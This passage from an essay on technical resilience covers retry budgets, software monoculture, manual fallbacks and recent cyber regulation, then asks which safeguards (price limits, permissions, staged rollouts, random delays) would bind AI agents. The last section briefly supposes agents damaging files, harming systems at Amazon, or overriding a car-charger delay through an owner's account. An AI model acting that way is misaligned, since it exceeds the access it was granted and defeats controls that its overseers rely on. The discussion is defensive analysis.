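Software can shed load too, by refusing some requests so that it can answer the rest. The programs that send the requests can help by limiting their retries. In *Site Reliability Engineering* (2016), Google's engineers describe a "retry budget", under which a program retries only while retries make up less than about a tenth of its requests. In the earlier example, a service that could handle 1,000 requests a second received 600 new ones, and unlimited use of two retries raised the load to 1,800. With the budget it would be

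600 × 1.1 = 660 requests a second

The queue would now shrink by itself. The service could recover while receiving up to about 909 new requests a second (1,000/1.1), whereas before it could recover only with fewer than 333. However, some requests would fail that would have succeeded on another attempt.

Retries multiply when services call each other in a chain. If three services in a row each make up to three attempts, one click can lead to 27 requests to the database at the end, so engineers often allow retries at only one level. Limits also help with automatic repairs. After its October 2025 outage, Amazon said it would restrict how much equipment its health checks could take out of service at once.

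### Two kinds of software instead of one

None of these limits removes a flaw that every machine shares. In September 2003, eight months after Slammer, Geer, Pfleeger and five other security specialists argued in *CyberInsecurity* (2003) that the world relied too heavily on Microsoft. They wanted governments to treat the dominance of one operating system as a security risk, and suggested that no system should run on more than half of the computers in a critical industry. Geer lost his job at the security company @Stake after the report (CIO Insight, *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia*, 2006). The specialists published it through a trade association whose members included Microsoft's competitors, but that doesn't affect whether the argument is right.

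The most obvious objection to variety is cost, because an organisation with two operating systems needs staff who understand both and has to test and update each. Two systems also have more flaws between them. Suppose an attacker has a 10% chance of breaking into either system, independently of the other. The chance of breaking into at least one is then 19% (1 − 0.9²), and the chance of breaking into both is 1%. Variety therefore helps keep a service running if either system can run it, but may make a company's secrets easier to steal if they can be reached from either one.

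Those figures depend on independence, which is hard to achieve. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had students at two universities independently write 27 programs to the same specification. In a million tests, the programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have by chance, because different people had made mistakes on the same difficult cases. Whole operating systems seem to share fewer flaws. In 2011, Miguel Garcia and colleagues compared about 15 years of reported vulnerabilities in 11 operating systems and found that several combinations had few in common. However, their comparison couldn't include flaws that nobody had found.

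Microsoft adopted a simpler form of variety in 2006, when it announced that Windows Vista would scramble the position of its code in memory. Every customer still ran the same program, but an attack that relied on a particular memory address would usually fail. This makes worms harder to write, and Geer felt "total vindication". Scrambling would not have prevented the CrowdStrike crash, because the same error occurs wherever the program is in memory.

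On this evidence, variety is worth paying for where a brief loss of service would be very damaging. An operator could, for example, use a second supplier of name servers or keep some computers without the usual security product. Requiring variety everywhere would be expensive, and might achieve little if the alternatives share a data file or a wrong assumption.

### Working by hand

When automatic systems fail, people can sometimes do the job themselves, which is far too slow to stop a cascade but can shorten the disruption. On 23 December 2015, attackers took over the control systems of three Ukrainian electricity companies and cut off about 225,000 customers. Staff drove to the substations and closed the switches by hand, restoring power within about six hours. The companies still had the staff to do this and equipment that worked without the computers, but a more automated company might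 have had neither.

Hospitals keep paper forms for the same purpose, and many used them during the CrowdStrike outage. Doctors can treat emergencies this way, but they work more slowly and can't easily look up a patient's history, so some hospitals postponed non-urgent operations. Airlines have more trouble, because there are too many possible crew assignments for people to sort out by telephone. When Southwest Airlines' scheduling software couldn't keep up after a winter storm in December 2022, staff tried to match crews and aircraft by hand, and the airline cancelled nearly 17,000 flights in about ten days.

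Skills also fade when people seldom use them. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described how automation leaves people with the rare, hard cases while taking away the routine work that would keep them in practice. In a 2014 study, Stephen Casner and colleagues asked 16 airline pilots to fly a Boeing 747 simulator with less and less automation. The pilots' hands-on flying was mostly still good, but many had trouble keeping track of where they were and what to do next. Keeping track is probably the more useful skill in a fast failure, since people first have to understand what has gone wrong.

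There is early evidence that AI can have a similar effect. In 2025, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported on doctors at four Polish clinics who had begun using AI to spot growths during colonoscopies. When these doctors worked without AI, they found at least one precancerous growth in 22% of examinations, down from 28% before AI was introduced. The study was not a randomised trial, so differences between the patients or a heavier workload could explain some of the fall.

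Practice is the obvious remedy, and it costs money every year, whereas the failure may never come.

### What the law requires

Laws can change what companies build and how soon others hear about a flaw, though they work too slowly to stop a failure within seconds. Since 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers of connected products to report severe security incidents and flaws that attackers are using, with a first warning due within 24 hours. ENISA's *CRA Single Reporting Platform Factsheet* (2026) describes the online reporting system, which opened the same day. Before the requirement took effect, companies mostly shared such information voluntarily, according to *Get Ready* (Werry, Kerr-Shaw and colleagues, 2026).

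Slammer infected nearly every machine it could within ten minutes, so a 24-hour deadline would not have stopped it. Such a deadline is better suited to slower campaigns such as Mirai, which grew for weeks.

The Act's main requirements apply from 11 December 2027 (ComplexDiscovery, 2026). Products will need secure default settings and, where this makes sense, automatic security updates turned on by default. That should leave fewer old cameras open to botnets. But automatic updates also give manufacturers the kind of direct route to every device that made the CrowdStrike crash possible, and the Act doesn't explicitly require them to release updates in stages.

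Britain has had narrower rules since 29 April 2024. Makers of connected consumer devices can't give them all the same default password, and must say how to report a flaw and how long they will provide security updates. The password ban would have blocked many of the 62 logins in Mirai's list, but the rules cover only new devices and set no minimum period for updates. Recent botnets also contain many cheap television boxes whose makers are hard for any one country to regulate.

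In finance, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act lets regulators supervise technology suppliers that many banks share. In November 2025, they named the first 19 critical suppliers, which included the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft but not CrowdStrike or Cloudflare. Regulators can inspect these suppliers and make recommendations, and national authorities can, as a last resort, require a bank to stop using one. This threat is weak if the bank has no alternative supplier.

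### Which safeguards would bind an AI agent?

Price limits, load shedding and retry limits all work without a person, and a staged rollout can be stopped automatically too. An exchange's price limits apply to every order, so an agent acting on a false headline can't sell at an absurd price. A pause is less certain to help. TradingAgents takes more than four minutes per decision, so a five-second pause like the one in 2010 would end long before it reached one. During a five-minute pause, an agent might check the news, or it might just prepare another sale.

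Retry limits are more reliable when the server enforces them. An agent that writes its own programs may leave out a retry budget, but it can't make a server accept more requests than its limit allows. Permissions also restrict an agent from outside. In November 2025, Microsoft described separate Windows accounts for AI agents, with access only to what the user grants, and a contained workspace that it was testing privately. Similar restrictions could have prevented the damage at Amazon that December, whether the agent or the engineer was at fault.

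Staged rollouts have a more serious gap. A company that first gives a new model to 1% of its users may find that the model deletes files by mistake, but it probably won't find out how the model behaves among many other agents. In Wang and Saxena's simulation, the false headline rarely caused a crash with 100 agents but always did with 300, so a small test group could look safe.

Permissions don't solve this either, because each agent may be doing something its owner has allowed. Limiting how many devices can act at once is a more direct safeguard. British rules already do this for home car chargers, which by default must wait a random time of up to ten minutes before starting or stopping on a schedule or a remote signal. If 140,000 chargers received the same instruction, their demand would grow by about 1.6 MW a second over ten minutes instead of jumping by nearly 1,000 MW. The delay works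 the same way whether the instruction comes from a person, a hacker or an AI agent. But owners can override it, and an agent with access to the owner's account might be able to as well.
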